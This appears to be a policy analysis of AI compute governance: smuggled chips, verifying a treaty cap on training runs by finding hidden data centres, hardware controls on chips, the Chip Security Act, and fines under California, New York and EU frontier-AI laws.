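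Enforcement raises the price of smuggled chips, and how far this reduces smuggling depends on how buyers respond to price. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman, shows that when demand is inelastic, meaning that a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by less than 1%, tougher enforcement increases both total spending on the illegal good and the resources that go into supplying it. If Chinese buyers have a fixed budget for smuggled chips, they buy a third fewer at 1.5 times the normal price and half as many at twice the price. If their demand is only half as responsive, they buy 18% fewer chips and spend 22% more at 1.5 times the normal price, and they buy 29% fewer and spend 41% more at twice the price.

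Nobody has measured this elasticity for chips. CNAS found that Chinese chips had been used for only two of the 22 notable models that were developed entirely in China by 2025 and whose hardware was known, which suggests that buyers had few good substitutes for Nvidia's chips and would pay a lot for them. Buyers also seem to switch to some extent between legal and illegal supply. While the United States restricted the H20 between April and July 2025, smugglers reportedly brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips, and lifting the restriction appeared to reduce black-market demand. The November 2026 rule on remote access removes another legal substitute and will probably shift some of that demand to smuggling, so the bureau may have to enforce the older rules more strictly to keep smuggling from increasing.

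Becker and his co-authors also compared prohibition with a tax on a legal good. The tax raises the price without requiring spending on police and prisons, and the revenue goes to the treasury instead of to smugglers. An export duty on AI chips would have the same advantages. It would work much better for a government that wants China to have fewer chips than for one that wants particular buyers to have none.

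The controls do seem to have limited China's total computing power. Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay up to double for chips they could obtain freely, so the markup is good evidence that the controls restrict supply. Based on Epoch AI's figures, China held roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, at the end of 2025, or about 9% of the world's compute. No one knows how much more it would have bought without the controls, and China's own limits on H20 imports make this harder to judge.

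A compute cap on individual developers would need much tighter enforcement than American export controls have had. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock is about as large as everything xAI, a leading American developer, held at the end of 2025. Much of it probably went to scattered buyers, since one vendor described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. But prosecutors allege shipments worth $510 million within a few weeks in spring 2025, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents at the average mix of chips in that case. Sun pleaded guilty more than a year later, and a conviction does not recover the chips.

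## Finding hidden data centres under a treaty cap

American export controls try to keep new chips away from certain buyers. A treaty capping the size of training runs would also have to cover chips that companies and governments already own, including those smuggled into China. Each government would want to know that the others were not training a forbidden model at an undeclared site. Verification is how one party to an agreement gains justified confidence that another is complying, and for a compute cap, much of it consists of finding data centres.

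### The draft agreement and its rivals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs face no oversight. The cap on further training of models that predate the treaty is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, because 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and anyone can download many of them.

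A second limit requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) to be in a declared site that inspectors can enter. Countries have 120 days to find and register these clusters and consolidate them in monitored sites. Large data centres can stay where they are, while owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Countries must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

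An appendix to the draft gives a slower timetable, in which authorities register sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest over two years. The two-year period contradicts the 120-day deadline for the smallest clusters, but is more believable. Scher and colleagues expect the 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce, and chose it partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

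Other proposals set much looser caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals with numerical caps. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) would both set the limit at 10²⁷. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have exceeded only the strictest of the four caps. The two loosest proposals also cap computing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

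A low cap leaves a wider safety margin if everyone complies, but it also makes much smaller data centres worth hiding.

### Why hidden capacity is the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing escape from monitoring, preventing uncontrolled chip acquisition, and detecting hidden capacity. They ask whether each task remains feasible as violations require less compute.

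Preventing escape means ensuring that nobody uses the chips in a declared site for a forbidden run. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements can do much of this, perhaps with help from controls built into the chips. If inspectors are still unsure, they can have the power cut off. A lower cap costs more because it brings more sites under supervision, but the inspectors know where every chip is.

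Governments would have to track each new chip from the factory to a declared site to stop anyone from acquiring chips outside the treaty's controls. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. A secret chip factory would be bigger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

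That may sound too confident, since the chips smuggled past American export controls came from this same concentrated supply chain. But the draft treaty would track chips until they are installed, whereas export controls have relied heavily on sellers to vet their customers. Koopmanschap and Barten also set aside legal and commercial obstacles. They make a good case that tracking would not fail just because clusters get smaller, but they don't show that it would work.

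Detecting hidden capacity means finding existing chips that nobody has declared. A lower cap makes this harder because smaller sites give off weaker signs and resemble many more ordinary buildings.

Sales records can help trace AI chips, but they leave some unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, that would be enough for ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000.

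Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also asking the suppliers of other specialised data centre components, since a buyer needs much more than chips.

### What gives a data centre away

A site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide. The chips alone draw about 70 megawatts, and networking and other equipment bring the total to around 150, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). That much electricity normally arrives through large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. Outsiders can often estimate a site's capacity too. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and a model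 of the cooling equipment to estimate one Nebraska site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts.

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents of computing power draws about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. Its cooling equipment reveals it, because removing 10 megawatts of heat takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

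A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs about 1 megawatt and can use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes also found on roofs or concrete pads at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with no distinguishing features on the outside. It needs only a packaged air-conditioning unit of the kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records become less useful as data centres get smaller. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility, although smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. At 100 kilowatts, a data centre is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. A foreign government also needs the utility's cooperation to see these records, but it can photograph the site from orbit without permission.

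In the only test of how small a data centre satellites can pick out, Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in images taken from above. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The physical differences in cooling equipment are better evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts, though Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

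Searching a country for data centres is harder than recognising one in a photograph. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Most of these sites are not being deliberately hidden.

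A state that deliberately hid its data centres could make them harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. Teague and colleagues studied an extreme case, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents on the sea bed, and found it possible but unlikely. Satellite images would be most likely to reveal it during construction, which requires specialised ships and shipyards. Maintenance would create further traffic. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues think a concealed site on land is the more likely problem, since staff and deliveries attract less attention there.

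### How long a hidden site would need

A treaty cap limits the total number of operations in a training run, but satellites can at best show how large a site is. The link between the two is time. If C is the cap in FLOP, N the number of chips, r the peak speed of each chip and u the utilisation (the share of peak speed that a training run achieves), the run reaches the cap after

T = C / (N × r × u)

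An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of them perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Transmission lines, very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
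| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips perform twice as fast as 16-bit. These assumptions divide every time in the table by 2.5. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, would then reach the banned amount of computation in two years instead of five.

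An evader willing to wait a year would need about 80,000 H100s at 40% utilisation to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, 8,000 to reach 10²⁶, 800 to reach 10²⁵ and 80 to reach 10²⁴. If the smallest facility visible to satellites has 10,000 H100s, satellite monitoring can comfortably support a cap of 10²⁷ and just about support one of 10²⁶, but it cannot support one of 10²⁵. At 10²⁴, the cluster would be more than a hundred times too small to detect.

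The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* fits these figures well. A site just under 10¹⁹ FLOP per second is about as small as satellites can reliably recognise, and such a site would take eight years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP cap. But enforcing even that cap would be uncertain against a state that was good at concealment, because Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that such a state could hide 80,000 H100s.

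With a low cap, inspectors also have to find the site before the training run starts. A site with 10,000 H100s might take many months to build, but it could then pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

Better chips make the problem worse because satellites detect signs of power use, not computation. The Omaha site has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI projects that in the third quarter of 2028 it will have 904,000 at 395 megawatts, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt. A 10-megawatt site with those newer chips would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10²⁷ operations in three and a half years. If a treaty tracked all new chips, a hidden site could use only those made before the treaty took effect, so each year of delay in signing would increase the compute that satellites might miss.

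### Koonin's case that there is nothing to see

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, thinks this kind of verification is hopeless. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials that inspectors can visit and count. He argues that a national AI programme has no "unique observable footprint". For example, he says that training a model with 70 billion weights on a rented cloud cluster looks the same from outside as weather forecasting. He adds that anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

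Koonin is right about models the size of his example, which is fairly small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (word fragment) in the training text. With 20 tokens per weight, a model of 70 billion weights takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below even the strictest ban. A thousand H100s could do this in 17 days, using about as much power as a large hospital. With ten times as much text, the run would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP but still take only 17 days on 10,000 H100s, a cluster at the edge of what satellites can recognise.

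He is also right that a photograph cannot show what the computers inside a building are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which is much more optimistic about verification, agrees that satellites probably cannot distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. But the rented cluster in his example belongs to a cloud company with an address and a customer list. Under the draft treaty it would be a declared site, so inspectors would not have to find it, but they would have to work out how the customer was using it.

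Koonin is wrong to extend the argument to the largest models and conclude that there is no facility to inspect and no material to interdict. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if recent growth continues, the largest training run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That is 250 times the size at which cooling equipment starts to reveal a site. The markup on smuggled chips suggests that interdiction is also possible to some extent.

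Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. If it takes 10²⁷ FLOP, the training site will probably be visible. If 10²⁴ is enough, Koonin's description is roughly right, and algorithmic progress is lowering the amount needed. Scher and colleagues set their cap in the range where his argument is strongest.

### What a lower cap costs

Inspectors can settle doubts about a particular building by going inside, since racks of servers are unmistakable, but the number of buildings makes this difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A data centre below 0.1 megawatts could be hidden in almost any commercial building with air conditioning.

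The table below shows roughly how this affects the cost of detection. It assumes that an evader will wait a year, that inspectors choose buildings at random and want a 75% chance of visiting any given one within that year, and that each visit costs $10,000. The cost per visit is only illustrative, and the figure of a million buildings for the strictest cap is probably too low.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Buildings to consider | Visits per year | Cost per year |
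|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | About 1,300 | 1,000 | $10 million |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | Up to 30,000 | 22,500 | $225 million |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 1 million or more | 750,000 | $7.5 billion |

The last of these costs is more than a hundred times what the American export control bureau spent on enforcement in 2025. If inspectors could afford only 1,000 visits a year, the chance of reaching a given site would be about 75% under the 10²⁶ cap, 3% under the 10²⁵ cap and 0.1% under the 10²⁴ cap. Under the 10²⁴ cap, the sanction would have to be a thousand times as large as the gain to deter a violation by random visits alone. Nearly all the visits would also be to people who had done nothing wrong.

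A sensible authority would use sales records, power records and satellite images to choose which buildings to inspect, rather than choosing at random. These sources are largely independent, so a building that looks normal in one may look odd in another. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no help at 100. For the smaller clusters, they rely on supply records, monitoring of the black market and informants.

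Smaller sites are also less likely to be exposed by informants, because fewer people know about them. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 98%. The chance falls to 33% with 20 people and to 10% with five. Choosing loyal staff would lower all of these figures, while generous rewards and a safe way to report would raise them.

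An evader could also spread a training run across many small clusters, each below the limit for monitoring. The draft already forbids this, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, acknowledges in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the ban might have been unenforceable. MIRI has added a second limit to the draft, requiring monitoring of any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

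MIRI thinks that such an operation would almost certainly be discovered, because it would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit each one. This is persuasive for a frontier-scale model, although the estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller experiments. It is much less persuasive for a model at the draft's own cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 80 H100s, or five clusters of 16, can reach in a year. Even if slow connections between the clusters doubled the number needed to ten, a handful of people could look after them. For violations that small, the treaty would depend almost entirely on accounting for nearly every chip before anyone could hide it.

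## Monitoring and limiting chips in known data centres

Inspectors who know where a cluster is still need to find out what its owner uses it for. A declared site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so an inspector who visited once a month would probably discover a forbidden run only after the model was trained. Technical controls on the chips could stop such a run or reveal it while it was in progress.

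### When a control is cheaper than a fine

A control built into chips costs money for every chip, including those of owners who would never break the rule, whereas a fine costs the state money only when it pursues someone.

Suppose 10,000 H100s cost $310 million and a control adds 1%, or $3.1 million. A forbidden run would do $1 billion of harm, and its developer could pay a fine of at most $100 million. If the run would earn only $30 million, inspections backed by the fine can deter it, and in a registered building the inspections may cost less than the control. If the run would earn $150 million, no fine the developer can pay will deter it. Ignoring the developer's gain, a control that always works is then worth buying if there is more than a 0.31% chance that this owner would attempt the run. If the control works only half the time, that chance must exceed 0.62%.

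Few of these controls exist yet in a form that would stand up to a determined owner. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. The ratings are "currently deployable" (working systems or prototypes exist), "near-term" (only engineering remains), "requires R&D" (plausible, but no working prototype exists) and "speculative" (only a concept).

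| Control | What it can establish | What it reveals about the owner | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Where the chip is | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Operating licence | The chip stops or slows without approval | Possibly how much it computes | Requires R&D |
| Limit on connections | Only approved groups of chips work together at full speed | The size of each group | Speculative in the chip; near-term for outside limits on cluster size |
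| Workload classification | A job looks like AI training | Power, network and chip usage | Currently deployable with a cooperative owner; near-term against a deceptive one |
| Re-running work | Declared work is what the owner said it was | Code, data and weights, unless both sides trust the computer that re-runs it | Requires R&D |

### Checking where a chip is

A trusted server can check how far away a chip could be by sending it a random number and timing the reply. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other device holds and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China.

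A slow response is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because the delay may come from distance or a congested network. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it is allowed to be, but it cannot prove that the owner has broken the rules, so somebody has to follow up on chips that respond late or not at all. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting it from abroad.

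Location checks are cheap. Ansari cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could hold the key for these checks.

### Licences to run and limits on connections

With an operating licence, the chip contains a small circuit that checks for a digitally signed permit. The permit allows a set amount of computation, which the circuit counts down as the chip works. Before the allowance runs out, the owner asks the authority for a new permit. If the authority refuses, the chip halts or slows down. In one scheme that Ansari describes, it slows to 1% of normal performance.

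Licences would change the economics of hidden sites as well as known ones. Inspectors looking for an undeclared cluster have to search thousands of buildings, but a cluster of licensed chips would stop working unless its owner came forward. The authority would need to know only how much each chip had computed, not what. The H100 already has counters for this, but Ansari considers them weak protection against a hostile owner because they were designed to find faults.

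A limit on connections between chips leaves each chip running but makes it hard to train a model across many of them, because the chips must keep exchanging results. Under one proposal, chips in an approved group could communicate at full speed, but traffic to any chip outside the group would have to stay below 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, sending one full update between groups for a model with a trillion two-byte weights would take about 33 minutes, compared with about two seconds at 900 gigabytes per second, the speed of an H100's fastest links.

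This would have been a serious obstacle to older training methods, which exchange results at every step. Newer methods exchange results much less often, and Ansari reports that start-ups have used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents. Nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would stop frontier training without hindering legitimate scientific computing. This control seems the most likely of the five to be obsolete before it reaches the market.

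### Reading power and network data

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. These records put an upper limit on the compute a job could have used. A customer who rents 500 H100s for ten days cannot perform more than about 4 × 10²³ operations at 16-bit precision, or twice that at 8-bit, so any job they run is below the 10²⁴ cap.

For larger jobs, a program can compare power use, network traffic and memory activity with the patterns of known workloads. According to Ansari, such programs have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

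A classifier that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs a month, 100 of which train AI models, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the training jobs and 5% of the others. It flags 95 training jobs and 495 others, so 16% of its alarms are correct. If billing records first narrow the list to 200 jobs large enough to break the cap, including all 100 training jobs, the classifier flags 95 training jobs and five others. The provider would have to add up each customer's jobs before narrowing the list, because a customer could otherwise avoid detection by splitting a large run into many small jobs.

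A correct alarm shows only that a customer is training a model, which the rules may allow. Checking whether the run is the one the developer declared requires examining the workload.

### Re-running a sample of the work

During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and records which data the model processes next. It then gives the inspector a hash of each snapshot, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer can therefore keep the files private but can't change them later without being detected. Later the inspector picks some segments between snapshots at random and reruns the training from the snapshot at the start of each. If the declared code and data produce the snapshot at the end, the record for that segment is genuine.

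Let s be the fraction of segments that the inspector re-runs, and let a violation span n segments. Each forbidden segment escapes the sample with probability 1 − s, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s at 1% and n at 300, this is about 95%.

| Share re-run (s) | 10 forbidden segments | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
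| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Re-running 1% of the work adds about 1% to the computing bill, or $1 million for a $100 million training run. Dividing the same work into segments half as long doubles n to 600 and raises the chance of detection to 99.8% without more re-running, but it requires more storage because each snapshot of a trillion-weight model takes at least two terabytes.

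The formula assumes that the inspector chooses segments at random after the developer has handed over the hashes, and that re-running a forbidden segment always exposes it. If re-runs expose only half of the forbidden segments they check, the chance of detection in the main example falls to 78%. Chips can also produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance for honest work to pass. If one honest segment in a thousand still fails, an inspector who re-runs 1,000 honest segments has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

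The formula's most important assumption is that the records are complete. If a developer leaves a run out of them, n is zero and no amount of sampling will find it, so the inspector has to account for all the computing that the site's chips could have done, including during the hours when they were supposedly idle. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up about 80% of a year's capacity. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up only 0.8%, which could easily be passed off as breakdowns and idle time, so a low cap is hard to enforce even at a site that inspectors can enter.

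Re-running also puts the developer's most valuable secrets on somebody else's computer. Ansari describes a proposal by Shavit to use a neutral cluster that both sides trust. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for states, combining a jointly checked data centre with special-purpose verification equipment in each side's own facilities. They conclude that states could not verify rules about data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate is more persuasive because it assumes difficult conditions, with rapid algorithmic progress and easy training across many small sites. But nobody has yet built the system, and a treaty signed now would have to rely on trust for five years, which is a long time.

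### Who pays

Manufacturers would pay first for changes to chips, and then their customers would. Ansari describes a design by Petrie with 10,000 separate licence-checking circuits on each chip, which together would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. If the circuits added 1% to the price, fitting them to 20.2 million chips, the number Epoch AI counted, would cost about $6 billion, which is less than random visits to enforce the 10²⁴ cap would cost every year.

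The comparison favours licences too much, though, because those 20.2 million chips don't have the circuits, and a hidden site would use the older chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the world's total compute doubled every year, today's chips would provide only 6% of it after four years. But all except those that had broken down would still be available, and a treaty that stopped the growth would also stop their share from shrinking.

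Until then, people have to do much of the monitoring. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the average pay and benefits of an export control employee at $240,000 a year. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes about five people, or $1.2 million a year per site. Covering 1,325 data centres, the upper estimate of the number above 10 megawatts, would cost $1.6 billion a year. Covering 30,000 sites would cost $36 billion a year, which is a strong argument for moving small clusters into larger buildings.

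Owners also bear a security risk, because any circuit that can report on a chip or stop it gives attackers a new target. Researchers have repeatedly broken into secure hardware such as SGX, a protected area in Intel's processors. A stolen licensing key could let an attacker shut down chips that hospitals or banks depend on, or let a violator keep forbidden chips running.

The authority might misuse a remote shut-off, for example by threatening to disable another country's chips in a trade dispute. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. Sharing control among governments creates other problems. If renewals require unanimous approval, any one government can shut down everybody's chips, and if shut-offs require it, a violator can veto its own punishment. A majority vote avoids both problems, but a country that expects to be outvoted has little reason to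 buy the chips.

### The Chip Security Act

American legislation on chip location is much more modest. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). On 8 December, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week on the annual defence bill, which includes the Act.

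*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version of the Act offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. This could be a location check of the kind described above, a periodic on-site audit, or a statement from a reliable company that it still controls the chips. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, so the Act would do little to verify a treaty that also bound American developers.

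The Act would raise the chance of detecting smuggled chips, but it would not stop them from working in the wrong country. Faster detection would still help deter smuggling. The smuggler in the earlier example, who resold chips at 1.5 times their cost, broke even at a 37% chance of a fine four years later. If the fine came after one year, the break-even chance would fall to 27.5%.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia already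 offers customers a tool for monitoring their chips across data centres, which suggests that at least basic tracking is feasible when customers cooperate.

Nvidia also objects to back doors, kill switches and spyware. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that the bill explicitly forbids them. That overstates the June text. Under that text, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. This is weaker than a ban, but it means the Act would not force manufacturers to redesign their chips.

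The cost is harder to determine. The Congressional Budget Office expects the government to spend $12 million by 2031, mostly on ten extra staff. Spread over a million exported chips, that is $12 each. But the estimate excludes what manufacturers would spend to add the mechanisms, because federal accounting rules do not treat a condition for an export licence as a mandate.

Some critics want the Act to go further. The blogger Laiba Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that audits need only be periodic, which might give smugglers time to prepare, and that the original bill set a 180-day deadline for the first mechanisms. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, checked before the chip could connect. That would move American law from detection to prevention, and Nvidia's objection to kill switches would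 apply in full.

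## Laws and bills that bind known developers

Regulators have to find smugglers and the owners of hidden data centres before they can punish them, but the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, are easy to find. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that the United States has five to ten of these companies and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. These firms have offices, bank accounts and employees whom a court can summon. They can pay large fines, and they will have to deal with the same regulators for years.

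Monitoring known developers closely need not cost much. A team of 20 inside each of ten developers would cost $48 million a year, assuming $240,000 per employee, the Congressional Budget Office's figure for export control staff. The US export control bureau spent more than $48 million on enforcement in 2025.

The laws passed so far make little use of these advantages. California and New York have set maximum fines too small to matter much to a frontier developer, and both states and the European Union rely heavily on what developers report about themselves.

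### Three laws and their penalties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and can then try to rebut the presumption. Unless it succeeds, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

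California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* estimates that this much training cost roughly $100 million in 2023, though the price keeps falling. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers less time to report incidents.

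| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Who receives incident reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | Test the model, reduce risks, secure it | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation |
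| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three cases the developer reports on itself. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend self-reporting for California in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that nobody yet knows which safety practices work best. California lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and lets public bodies check it. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework.

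Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and SB 53 has applied only since January of that year. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework promised. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

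The dispute was about the wording of a document that OpenAI had written. A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less, or to write vague promises whose breach is hard to prove. The regulator can counter this only by setting a minimum standard for what the framework must contain.

### Comparing the fine with the gain

SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to publish or report required information or to follow their safety frameworks, but it does not forbid anyone to train or release a powerful model. A violator therefore gains whatever it saves by skipping those steps. That may be a few people's salaries if it skips paperwork, but it can be much more if it skips safety tests that would delay a release.

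Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to raise that revenue by 1%, or $500 million a year. Each day of delay costs it about $1.4 million in sales, so delaying release by a week to finish tests costs $9.6 million. If it skips the tests and faces a 50% chance of California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, its expected fine is $0.5 million. That equals about nine hours of the extra revenue, or 0.05% of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

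The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would increase fines the longer a violation lasts. The version introduced in July 2026 allows up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

| Rule | Maximum fine | Expected fine at p = 0.5 | Extra revenue of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | 9 hours |
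| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | 26 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (July), one violation lasting 100 days | $100 million | $50 million | 5 weeks |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $750 million | 18 months |

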